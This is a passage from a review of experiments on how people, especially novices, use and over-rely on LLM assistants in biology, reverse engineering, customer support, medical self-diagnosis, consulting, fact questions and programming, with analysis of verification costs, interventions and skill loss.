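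With an LLM, the novices' "understanding rate" rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (about 98%, calculated from the unrounded rates) and was no longer measurably different from the experts' rate. The experts gained little from the LLM.

The rate is the score divided by the time taken, so it doesn't show whether novices understood more by the end. Someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate (0.1 points per minute) than someone who scores 6 points in 80 minutes (0.075), despite understanding a third as much. Participants chose when to stop, so a higher rate could come from better understanding, stopping sooner, or both. The 98% figure is therefore not enough to distinguish real uplift from accelerated implementation.

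These novices had more experience than the word suggests, averaging two years to the experts' six, and Basque and colleagues recruited people who had already used LLMs for this kind of work. The novices' results also varied widely. When the researchers ranked all 48 participants by their understanding rate on the program they analysed with an LLM, novices took five of the top ten places and nine of the bottom ten.

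The weakest performers averaged 3.4 queries about each function (a small unit of code), compared with 1.7 among the strongest. People who asked all their questions when they first looked at a function also tended to do better. As in the laboratory trials, though, people may have asked more because they were struggling.

Some of the extra output seems to have been of little use. Novices added 67 names, comments and other labels to the code with an LLM, compared with 41 without. Labels people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but labels the LLM wrote were not. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes a person commit to an idea of what the code does. Alternatively, people who already understand the code may find it easier to name things.

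The LLMs didn't increase the number of explanations containing a mistake, which was ten both for people using an LLM and for people working without one. But three people each reported a nonexistent security flaw after an LLM suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the code concerned. They couldn't run the program, so they had no quick way to find out that the suggestion was wrong.

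### Customer support

Studies of ordinary jobs have included far more people. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an assistant, built on GPT-3, that read each customer's messages and suggested replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore.

With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. After two months, new workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach. The company didn't choose at random who got the assistant first, so other differences between workers could have affected the results. The study is still good evidence that beginners benefit greatly,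 because it measured problems solved in real work over many months.

The system also read the conversation itself, so beginners didn't need to know what to ask or which details to include, which is the hardest part of using a chat assistant. It made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, and this probably reduced the amount of bad advice.

Workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average. Those who followed the most in their first month gained close to 25% in productivity, and those who followed the fewest gained 10%. The difference could mean that many workers rejected good suggestions, or that those who followed more had customers whose problems the assistant handled well.

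Software failures sometimes cut off the suggestions, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see how much of their improvement workers kept without them. During outages, workers finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they first used the assistant. The improvement was greater for workers who had used the assistant longer, and it appeared only among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning.

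This suggests that some workers learned from the suggestions, but it isn't strong evidence. The researchers could measure only how long the chats lasted, not whether workers solved the problem. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. The speed-up during outages was also larger than the 10% to 15% measured while the assistant was working. It would be odd for workers to do better without the assistant than with it, so the chats during outages may have been easier.

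A later experiment distinguished more clearly between working faster and solving more problems. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some support workers at the online retailer Alibaba an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. These workers finished faster and got better customer ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other workers' customers to come back with the same problem within three days.

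This is close to accelerated implementation, except that customers also had a better experience. Weaker workers gained the most in speed and ratings. The best fifth of workers received lower ratings and had more customers return.

Over-reliance seems unlikely to explain the decline among Alibaba's best workers, because they used the assistant less than others and were more sceptical of it. They handled several chats at once, and when they had the assistant, they spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. In the earlier study, resolution rates and customer ratings also fell slightly among the most skilled workers. But these workers followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider over-reliance a possible cause.

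### Novices compared with the model alone

In the biology study, the best model working alone usually scored higher than novices with access to models. On LAB-Bench, a public test of practical biology skills, LLMs alone scored 60.5% and novices with LLMs scored 42.2%. The novices would probably have scored higher if they had pasted in every question and copied the model's answer.

A simple formula shows how much the novices must have lost:

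final accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × b.

Here m is the share of questions the model gets right, a is the share of those right answers that the person also submits, and b is the share of the model's wrong answers that the person corrects. If the models were as accurate in conversation as they were alone, m is 0.605. Then a is at most 0.70, its value if novices corrected none of the errors, so they lost at least 30% of the right answers. If they corrected 10% of the errors, they lost about 37%. The more errors they corrected, the more right answers they must have discarded or never obtained.

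The comparison is slightly unfair to the novices, who had several models and didn't know which would score highest. On one test they did about as well as the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, they beat the best model by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation between a person and an LLM is especially useful for open-ended questions. But this result is weak evidence, because a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early.

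To understand the gap, Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 features of the participants' written responses. Seven were measurements such as word count, and 21 were yes-or-no labels for behaviours such as asking for a direct answer or expressing confusion. An LLM did much of the labelling without information about which group a response came from.

According to these labels, 83% of the participants with LLMs tried to verify an LLM's output at least once. About 81% asked for a direct answer to a key question, and 52% expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. These percentages are hard to interpret because they fit a total of 77 cases, while the whole study had only 57 participants. The study must have counted some people more than once, probably because they took several tests.

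Novices who deferred more to the LLMs tended to score higher, and Zhang and colleagues think under-reliance partly explains the gap. This makes sense for questions that novices got right only about 5% of the time without an LLM, because replacing the model's answer with their own would rarely have helped. Refusals probably explain little of the gap, since about 90% of participants showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

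Checking didn't make participants very good at judging whether they were right. Those who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with LLMs and 35% without. Comparing several models works only if a novice can tell which one to believe when the models disagree.

### Symptoms left out and diagnoses passed over

A trial of medical advice shows more clearly where people lose the benefit of a model's help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to imagine that they had the symptoms described in a medical scenario. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or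 their own knowledge.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They also did worse than people without a chat assistant, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people with assistants had succeeded, about 47% of those without would have.

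About half of this loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with participants, compared with about 95% when given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the participant never mentioned any more symptoms.

This is a failure of elicitation, but it's hard to blame the participants, because someone without medical training doesn't know which symptoms matter. A doctor would ask about them. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one response correctly recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

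The rest of the loss happened after a relevant condition had come up. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers. At least half of the people who saw one therefore didn't include one in their answer, which is under-reliance by the usual definition.

But trusting the models more wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking at random from the assistant's suggestions. A person could reject a right suggestion and accept a wrong one in the same conversation.

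The scoring may also exaggerate the second loss. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so a longer list was more likely to count. Some people may have written down only the condition they thought most likely. But the scoring can't explain the whole loss, because the people without assistants did better under the same rule.

The results for choosing what to do next were less dramatic. People with assistants chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as people without them. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases, so many people would have chosen the wrong plan even if they had followed the models' advice perfectly.

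The researchers collected these data in 2024, and newer models are much better at medicine. They may also ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. But it isn't safe to assume this from tests without human users. People using models that scored above 80% on medical exam questions sometimes had success rates below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios.

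Participants were paid £2.25 to answer for an imaginary patient, so they may also have tried less hard than someone who is ill. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, and they don't have a written description of their symptoms to refer to. The trial can't show which of these differences matters more.

### When help made results worse

In two well-known trials, access to GPT-4 lowered some people's performance. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 management consultants. They first released their results in 2023, so the model is now several generations old. The title refers to the uneven abilities of AI, which may do one task well and fail at another that seems as hard to a person.

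On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing and marketing a new product, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. Those who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong, because the figures in a spreadsheet pointed to one answer and details in some interview notes pointed to another. According to HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On average, the success rate of the two GPT-4 groups was 19 percentage points lower than that of the group without AI.

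This is strong evidence that over-reliance can make skilled people worse at work they normally do well. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose a case that GPT-4 handles badly. It is also limited evidence about novices, who would presumably have started well below 84.5%, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The result for the consultants with prompt training suggests that elicitation isn't the whole problem, since better prompts are little help to someone who then believes a wrong answer.

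In the second trial, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months and gave some of them an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. It made businesses that were already struggling do nearly 10% worse, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%.

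Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, so how they questioned the assistant doesn't seem to explain the difference. The published version of the study attributes it to which suggestions they chose to carry out. An assistant might reasonably suggest lower prices, more advertising or a new product, but each could help one shop and hurt another. Weaker owners may be less able to tell which suggestions fit their business. Because the same advice could be right or wrong depending on who followed it, this isn't quite over-reliance.

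These results come from separate analyses of weaker and stronger businesses, and the gain for the stronger ones is the less certain result. Still, they are a useful exception to the customer-support studies, where the weakest workers gained the most.

Training people to think through a problem might help them choose better. *Training Novices to Think, or Giving Them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,053 first-year business students to training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither. The researchers measured how logically the students argued, whether they considered what would prove them wrong, how well they explained causes, and the quality, number and variety of their ideas, and compared the students' solutions with those of experts.

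For every outcome, at least one of the two treatments helped and neither did harm. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that students are better off with both. This is more encouraging than the result from Kenya, but the two trials measured different things. The students' answers weren't tested on customers, and some students could have done worse even though the average didn't fall. The finding also doesn't show that the training made students better at using ChatGPT, which would require ChatGPT to help trained students more than untrained ones.

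### Why the results differ between tasks

Three features of a task might explain when an assistant helps: how quickly errors become apparent, how many steps depend on each other, and whether the answer is the product. The entries below are rough judgements, and the last column describes novices or weaker performers where the researchers reported their results separately.

| Task | When an error shows | Dependent steps | Is the answer the product? | Effect of the assistant |
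|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Often within minutes | Few | Mostly | More problems solved per hour in one study; faster chats in another |
| Biology questions | Not during the test | Usually few | Yes | Large gain in accuracy |
| Reverse engineering | Slowly, without running the program | Many | Yes, a written explanation | More understanding per minute |
| Medical scenarios | Not during the trial | Few | Yes | Fewer relevant conditions named; no change in choice of action |
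| Consultants' difficult case | Not during the task | Several sources to combine | Yes | Lower accuracy |
| Running a small business | After weeks or months | Many | No, the owner must act on it | Worse results for weaker businesses |

None of these features explains all the results. Support workers probably learn from fast feedback which suggestions to use, but novices also gained a great deal on biology questions without any feedback, probably because the models were right much more often than the novices were.

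The biology and medical tasks had nearly opposite results, even though they look almost the same in the table. One difference is how well people did without the assistant. The biology novices were right about 5% of the time on their own, so the assistant could hardly make them less accurate. In the medical trial, nearly half of the people without an assistant named a relevant condition, so an assistant could leave people worse off by distracting them from a good first guess or a useful website.

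The trials also differed in how the model got its information. A written biology question contains most of what a model needs, and the customer-support system could read the whole chat. In the medical trial, participants had to decide which parts of the patient's story to pass on. How much a novice must know to describe a problem may therefore matter as much as how difficult the problem is.

Dependence between steps probably matters too, although the evidence from screen-based work is thin. Most of the biology questions were independent, so a wrong answer to one didn't affect the next. The one long task with sequential steps showed no gain. The Kenyan owners were in a position closer to that of a novice in a laboratory, because they had to choose among suggestions, act on them and wait for the results, by which time much else in the business had changed.

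## Experiments in which the advice is known to be right or wrong

A good assistant can raise people's scores even if they never notice its mistakes. Someone who copies every answer will score 80% if the assistant is right 80% of the time and 60% if it is right 60% of the time, even though they are equally careless in both cases. To measure over-reliance separately from the assistant's accuracy, researchers need to know which advice was wrong. They can plant errors, randomly show people right or wrong answers, or choose questions that the model tends to get wrong.

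### Splitting one score into two

When researchers know which advice was right, they can split people's overall accuracy into two parts:

assisted accuracy = p × (accuracy when the advice is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong).

Here p is the share of advice that is right. The formula is the same as for the biology novices, but in these experiments researchers can measure both accuracies. The second, accuracy when the advice is wrong, is close to the error-catching rate, though a person can recognise wrong advice and still give a different wrong answer.

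In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people which SUV in each of several pairs had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the other 51 used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate (92% and 95%), but the LLM group took 1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4.

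The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner. The LLM often gave this car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. On this pair, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of people with the LLM. All 27 people who got a wrong answer from the LLM chose the wrong car, and all 24 who got a right answer chose the right one. In the formula, p is 47%, accuracy with right advice is 100% and accuracy with wrong advice is zero.

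Users partly determined p. Most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted the task instructions into the tool, while the 11 people who asked four or more questions all got right answers. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), the published version of the study by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, explains that the tool always gave the same response to the same query, so these differences came from how people asked. A person can therefore avoid a wrong answer by asking better questions, without ever catching an error. Current assistants would probably get the cargo space right, but the example still shows how completely people can follow a tool that has just been right four times.

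### When the total barely moves

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Sampura Research led the project, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, including Stanford. Many questions resembled the work of overseeing an AI, such as deciding whether a chatbot had been deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task.

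One group answered alone. A second group saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short rationale. A third group worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which divided each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers scored the most common answer. The accuracies in the third column are calculated from the paper's other figures.

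| Kind of help | Model right when working alone | People's accuracy where the model was right | People's accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 65.3% | 76.2% → 83.5% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 63.4% | 77.7% → 89.2% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

With Sonnet's help, people gained 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right, which raised their overall accuracy by 4.8 points. They lost 16.1 points on the questions it got wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would see a drop of less than one point and might conclude that the assistant had hardly affected people's judgement.

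If these gains and losses stayed the same size, Sonnet's help would raise overall accuracy when the model was right more than about 69% of the time. At 90%, it would add about 5 points, though people would be no better at catching errors.

The loss matters most when a person is there to catch the model's mistakes. Without help, people judging detailed plans for the household robot correctly rejected 89.7% of the unsafe ones. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's possible answers and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. Unassisted people and Sonnet also tended to fail on different questions, so a method that picked the right answer whenever either had it would score 78.0%. Pairing Sonnet with assisted people instead would reduce that score to about 72.4%. No such method exists, and the automatic ones that Shi and colleagues tried did no better on average than always using the more accurate of the two.

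The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed. But differences in ability are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because less able people should have done worse on all the questions, and the assisted people did better on the ones the model got right.

A bigger problem is that "right" and "wrong" describe the model's answer when it worked alone, which wasn't always the advice people saw. On two of the eight data sets, the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping people. One of these was a set of 300 hard factual questions, on which Sonnet's possible answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. Without that set, Sonnet's help would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of lowering it.

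One of those factual questions also shows how help can go wrong when a task has many dependent steps. People had to identify a Danish film director from the gaps between his birth year and those of two other Danes. Gemini answered correctly on its own. When it helped people, it filled in some of the intermediate facts and left others blank. Three people each started from a different fact and arrived at a different wrong director. Of the three people who worked alone, one found the right director. The researchers coded the model as right on this question, but no one who used its help could have got the right answer by copying what it gave them.

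### "I don't know"

Most of these experiments record whether people answer correctly, but a person can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. These details rarely appear in writing, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered incorrectly. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

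In the first four experiments below, people with AI chose whether to ask for its answer. In the last, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Where there was an incentive, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Incentive | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
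| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without incentives, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the last three experiments. In experiment 3, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%. About 30 points of that increase replaced "I don't know" answers, and about 17 replaced answers that would have been right. The AI therefore both filled gaps in people's knowledge with errors and led people away from answers they knew or could have guessed.

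Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 without incentives and from 37.7 to 73.5 with them.

Incentives made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, people asked for the AI's answer 4.53 times out of six when money was at stake and 5.27 times when it wasn't, and they were right more often with money at stake. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. At the rates in the table, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 3 cents. Access to AI didn't weaken the effect of incentives on declining in any of the three experiments that tested this, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted it would.

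The researchers go too far in arguing that relying on the AI can't have been sensible because its answers were wrong. Participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the model fail, and many had presumably used assistants that were usually right. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they have a better than even chance of being right. People whose confidence was around 74 out of 100 had good reason to answer given that belief, and their mistake was to be so confident.

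The results also can't show how often people stop saying "I don't know" in ordinary use. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the questions right, though all three the researchers checked failed on the hardest one. If an assistant is usually right, people will usually do better by giving its answer than by declining to answer.

### Fluency taken for accuracy

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people treat a fluent answer as if it were accurate. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because they never compared fluent answers with clumsy ones.

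Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer by changing an answer's style while keeping its content the same. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Some people saw plain answers, and others saw them rewritten with emojis and a friendly opening ("Amazing question!"). When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than the plain one, so style alone can increase over-reliance. However, the plain answers were also fluent, so the study tested the effect of warmth rather than fluency.

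The wording of Sonnet's rationales may have had a similar effect in the study by Shi and colleagues. People didn't know which answer was the model's top answer. Yet when that answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. These questions had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

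In one case, Sonnet's rationale for the wrong answer it favoured included a flat statement that a chatbot had been truthful, while its rationale for the right answer was hedged with "one could argue". The model's confidence seems to have affected its wording. Some of these questions may also have misled people and the model in the same way, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole result. Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations raise agreement fits this mechanism too, but an explanation adds content as well as polish.

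### A lower threshold for answering

Marcoccia and colleagues also propose that having an answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Suppose someone answers whenever their confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise says "I don't know". An assistant could make them answer more often by lowering the threshold or by raising their confidence.

The large rise in confidence suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the effect. The threshold may also have moved, but showing this would require testing whether people with AI were more likely to answer than equally confident people without it. If the threshold has moved, reminding people that they can decline might help, but people who feel sure of a wrong answer have no reason to decline.

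In experiment 4, "I don't know" responses nearly disappeared even though nobody had asked for the answer, which suggests that this can happen without people deciding to consult an assistant.

### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, and most of the time it only confirms that the assistant was right. It is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × L > c,

where d is the chance that the check reveals an error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of checking. As assistants improve, p rises and each check becomes less likely to pay off. A person can then reasonably check less, even though the remaining errors do as much damage as before. On a complex task, L can be very large, because one early error may waste weeks of work.

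In most experiments L is tiny. Yazan and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour plus 10p for each right answer. At the hourly rate, participants earned 10p in about 29 seconds. Since the chatbot was wrong half the time, even a check that always found the right answer was financially worthwhile only if it took less than about 14 seconds. Spatharioti and colleagues paid a flat fee, so their participants had no financial reason to check. These studies may therefore overstate how readily people accept answers when the outcome matters to them.

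But the effort of checking doesn't explain why people behaved so differently when checking took the same effort. Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages participants visited and found that some checked every answer and others never checked. Whether participants checked depended more on the person, especially how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so finding errors may have lowered the trust of those who checked.

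Yazan and colleagues treat constant checking as a form of under-reliance, but checking an answer isn't the same as rejecting it, and constant checking seems sensible when a chatbot is wrong half the time. Their figures probably overstate how much people normally check, since participants had installed software that tracked their browsing and had a web search button next to the chatbot. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying, but it also removes some of those who relied on the chatbot most.

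### Not knowing enough to check

A check can also fail because the person can't interpret what they find, which makes d small. In the SUV experiment, the tool reported an oddly small cargo space for a large car. Someone who knew cars might have noticed, but no one who got this figure asked about it again.

Yazan and colleagues wrote questions for which web sources conflict, such as which country has the most forest per person. (The right answer to that question changed after the experiment ended.) People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, perhaps because they couldn't tell which page to believe. People who knew more about chatbots did better than others when the chatbot was wrong.

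People who consulted another AI source were also more accurate. Novices can easily do this, and it probably works better than questioning the same assistant, which is what some people in Liu and colleagues' log study did. But Yazan and colleagues had generated answers repeatedly until they got a wrong one, so a second AI had a good chance of being right. In ordinary use, two models may make the same error. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's right and wrong answers correlated more strongly with Gemini's (0.60) than with those of unassisted people (0.41).

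Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why people follow wrong advice, because some follow it on questions they could have answered alone. In Shi and colleagues' study, unassisted people were right on more than a third of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and Sonnet's help reduced those correct answers by over two fifths. The same thing happened with the film questions. But for a novice who would almost never have been right alone, lack of knowledge is probably the most important factor.

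### What reduces over-reliance, and at what price

A warning that reduces over-reliance may also make people reject good advice. An experiment in which the advice is nearly always wrong can't measure this effect, so the incentives that helped in the film experiments might have made people too sceptical of a better assistant.

The comparison of 400 people by Bo and colleagues can measure it, because GPT-4o's advice was right about half the time. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and each of the other three saw it with one change:

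- a sentence at the end reminding them to verify the information
- red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- the reasoning without the final answer, which people had to work out for themselves

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio (1 = no better than chance) |
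|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 percentage points, but people followed right advice 14 points less often. Withholding the answer reduced over-reliance by 19 points and the following of right advice by 8. If these figures are accurate, highlighting leads to more good decisions than plain advice only when the advice is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. For withholding the answer, the limit is about 70%. The drops in following right advice could be due to chance, so the true drops may be smaller or larger.

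Some of this over-reliance was harmless, because switching from one wrong answer to another counted as over-reliance, and people's first answers to the logic questions were right only 36% of the time. None of the three changes measurably affected the share of questions people got right.

The reminder looks best because it reduced over-reliance with no apparent drawback, but the evidence for it is weak. The improvement in the ratio had a P value of 0.04, was one of a dozen such comparisons, and rested on two logic questions. It didn't appear clearly in the bean estimates. In Skitka's flight task, adding the word "Verify" to every prompt made no difference, and Bo and colleagues themselves expect people to start ignoring a warning that is always there.

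Withholding the answer had a clearer downside in the bean task, where people had to do the last calculation themselves to find out what the assistant recommended. The share who moved at all towards advice that would have improved their estimate fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who were shown the answer. Some seem to have decided that the answer wasn't worth the effort, and so to have ignored the advice rather than accepting it unchecked.

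Highlighting worked much better in a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, with 120 people and a tool based on GPT-3. On the pair of cars designed to mislead the tool, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, 53% with doubtful numbers marked in red, and 58% with reliable numbers also marked in green. Accuracy on the easier pairs stayed about the same. Among people who asked the tool for the whole comparison at once, highlighting prompted 15 of 31 to ask a useful follow-up question when the tool was likely to be wrong, and 5 of 24 when it was right.

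This was close to the best possible case for highlighting. The researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the difficult pair, so the red marks usually pointed to a real error, and asking again brought the right answer. In the logic task, by contrast, the marks showed which words were less predictable to the model, and an argument can be wrong even if every word in it is predictable. People also couldn't ask follow-up questions in that task. Highlighting seems to help when it points to the actual error and the person has some way to check it. The SUV result also shows that people are sometimes able to check and need only a hint about where to look.

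Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the advice. Bo and colleagues point out that asking people to answer first may have this effect. Because everyone in their experiment answered first, it can't show how much doing so helps. But answering first wasn't enough to prevent over-reliance, since people who saw plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answer.

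Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach on questions where the model is confidently wrong. They also cite an earlier fact-checking study, led by one of the same researchers, in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Both methods may suit novices less well, who often have no first answer to give and may not be able to judge the evidence without the verdict.

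## Tests taken after the assistant is removed

A novice who doesn't know enough to judge an assistant's answer can try to learn more, usually by practising. Practising with the assistant might teach them, or the assistant might do the work they would have learned from. To find out which, researchers have some people practise with an assistant and others without one, then take the assistant away and give everyone the same test.

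A test without the assistant measures how much people can do themselves. The result matters for complex tasks because people may later have to find and fix an assistant's mistake in work they accepted without reading.

If the group that used the assistant scores lower than the comparison group, both groups may still have learned something, with the assistant group learning less. The lower score alone doesn't show that the assistant damaged anyone's abilities.

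### Developers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers, run through a research programme at Anthropic. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

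The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's own account. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported effect size, runs from roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so the loss was probably real but could have been small or very large.

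The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a person needs to repair an assistant's work. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but they plausibly explain the gap by the errors each group had to deal with. The typical person without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical person with it. People without it also met more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio itself, and had to work out the cause.

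The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. Because the time limit cut those four attempts short, the comparison probably understates the time saved. People with the assistant completed the tasks at least as often, so this isn't accelerated implementation, but they understood less of what they had completed.

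Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with the assistant into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
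| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, almost the same as people who had no assistant. The better ways of using the assistant seem to have avoided the loss without adding much learning. Copying the code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so slowing people down is probably not enough.

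These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so, as with heavy use in the laboratory trials, those who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling most, and those who asked about concepts may have known more to begin with.

The participants were also new only to Trio, and more than half had been programming for at least seven years. True beginners would have less knowledge to fall back on when the assistant was gone, but they might also learn less if they worked without it. In a pilot with 20 people, only 60% of those without the assistant finished, partly because they got stuck on Python syntax. The researchers therefore added syntax hints to the main study.

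*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar gap among 55 programming students. Those who had used AI scored 0.41 on a quiz about their own work, compared with 0.53 for the others. Immediately after handing in their programs, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the other group. The gap in quiz scores was the same 48 hours later, so the AI group took in less but did not forget faster. People can reread code they don't remember, but they will probably take longer to find an error in it.

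### Fewer right answers and more skipped problems

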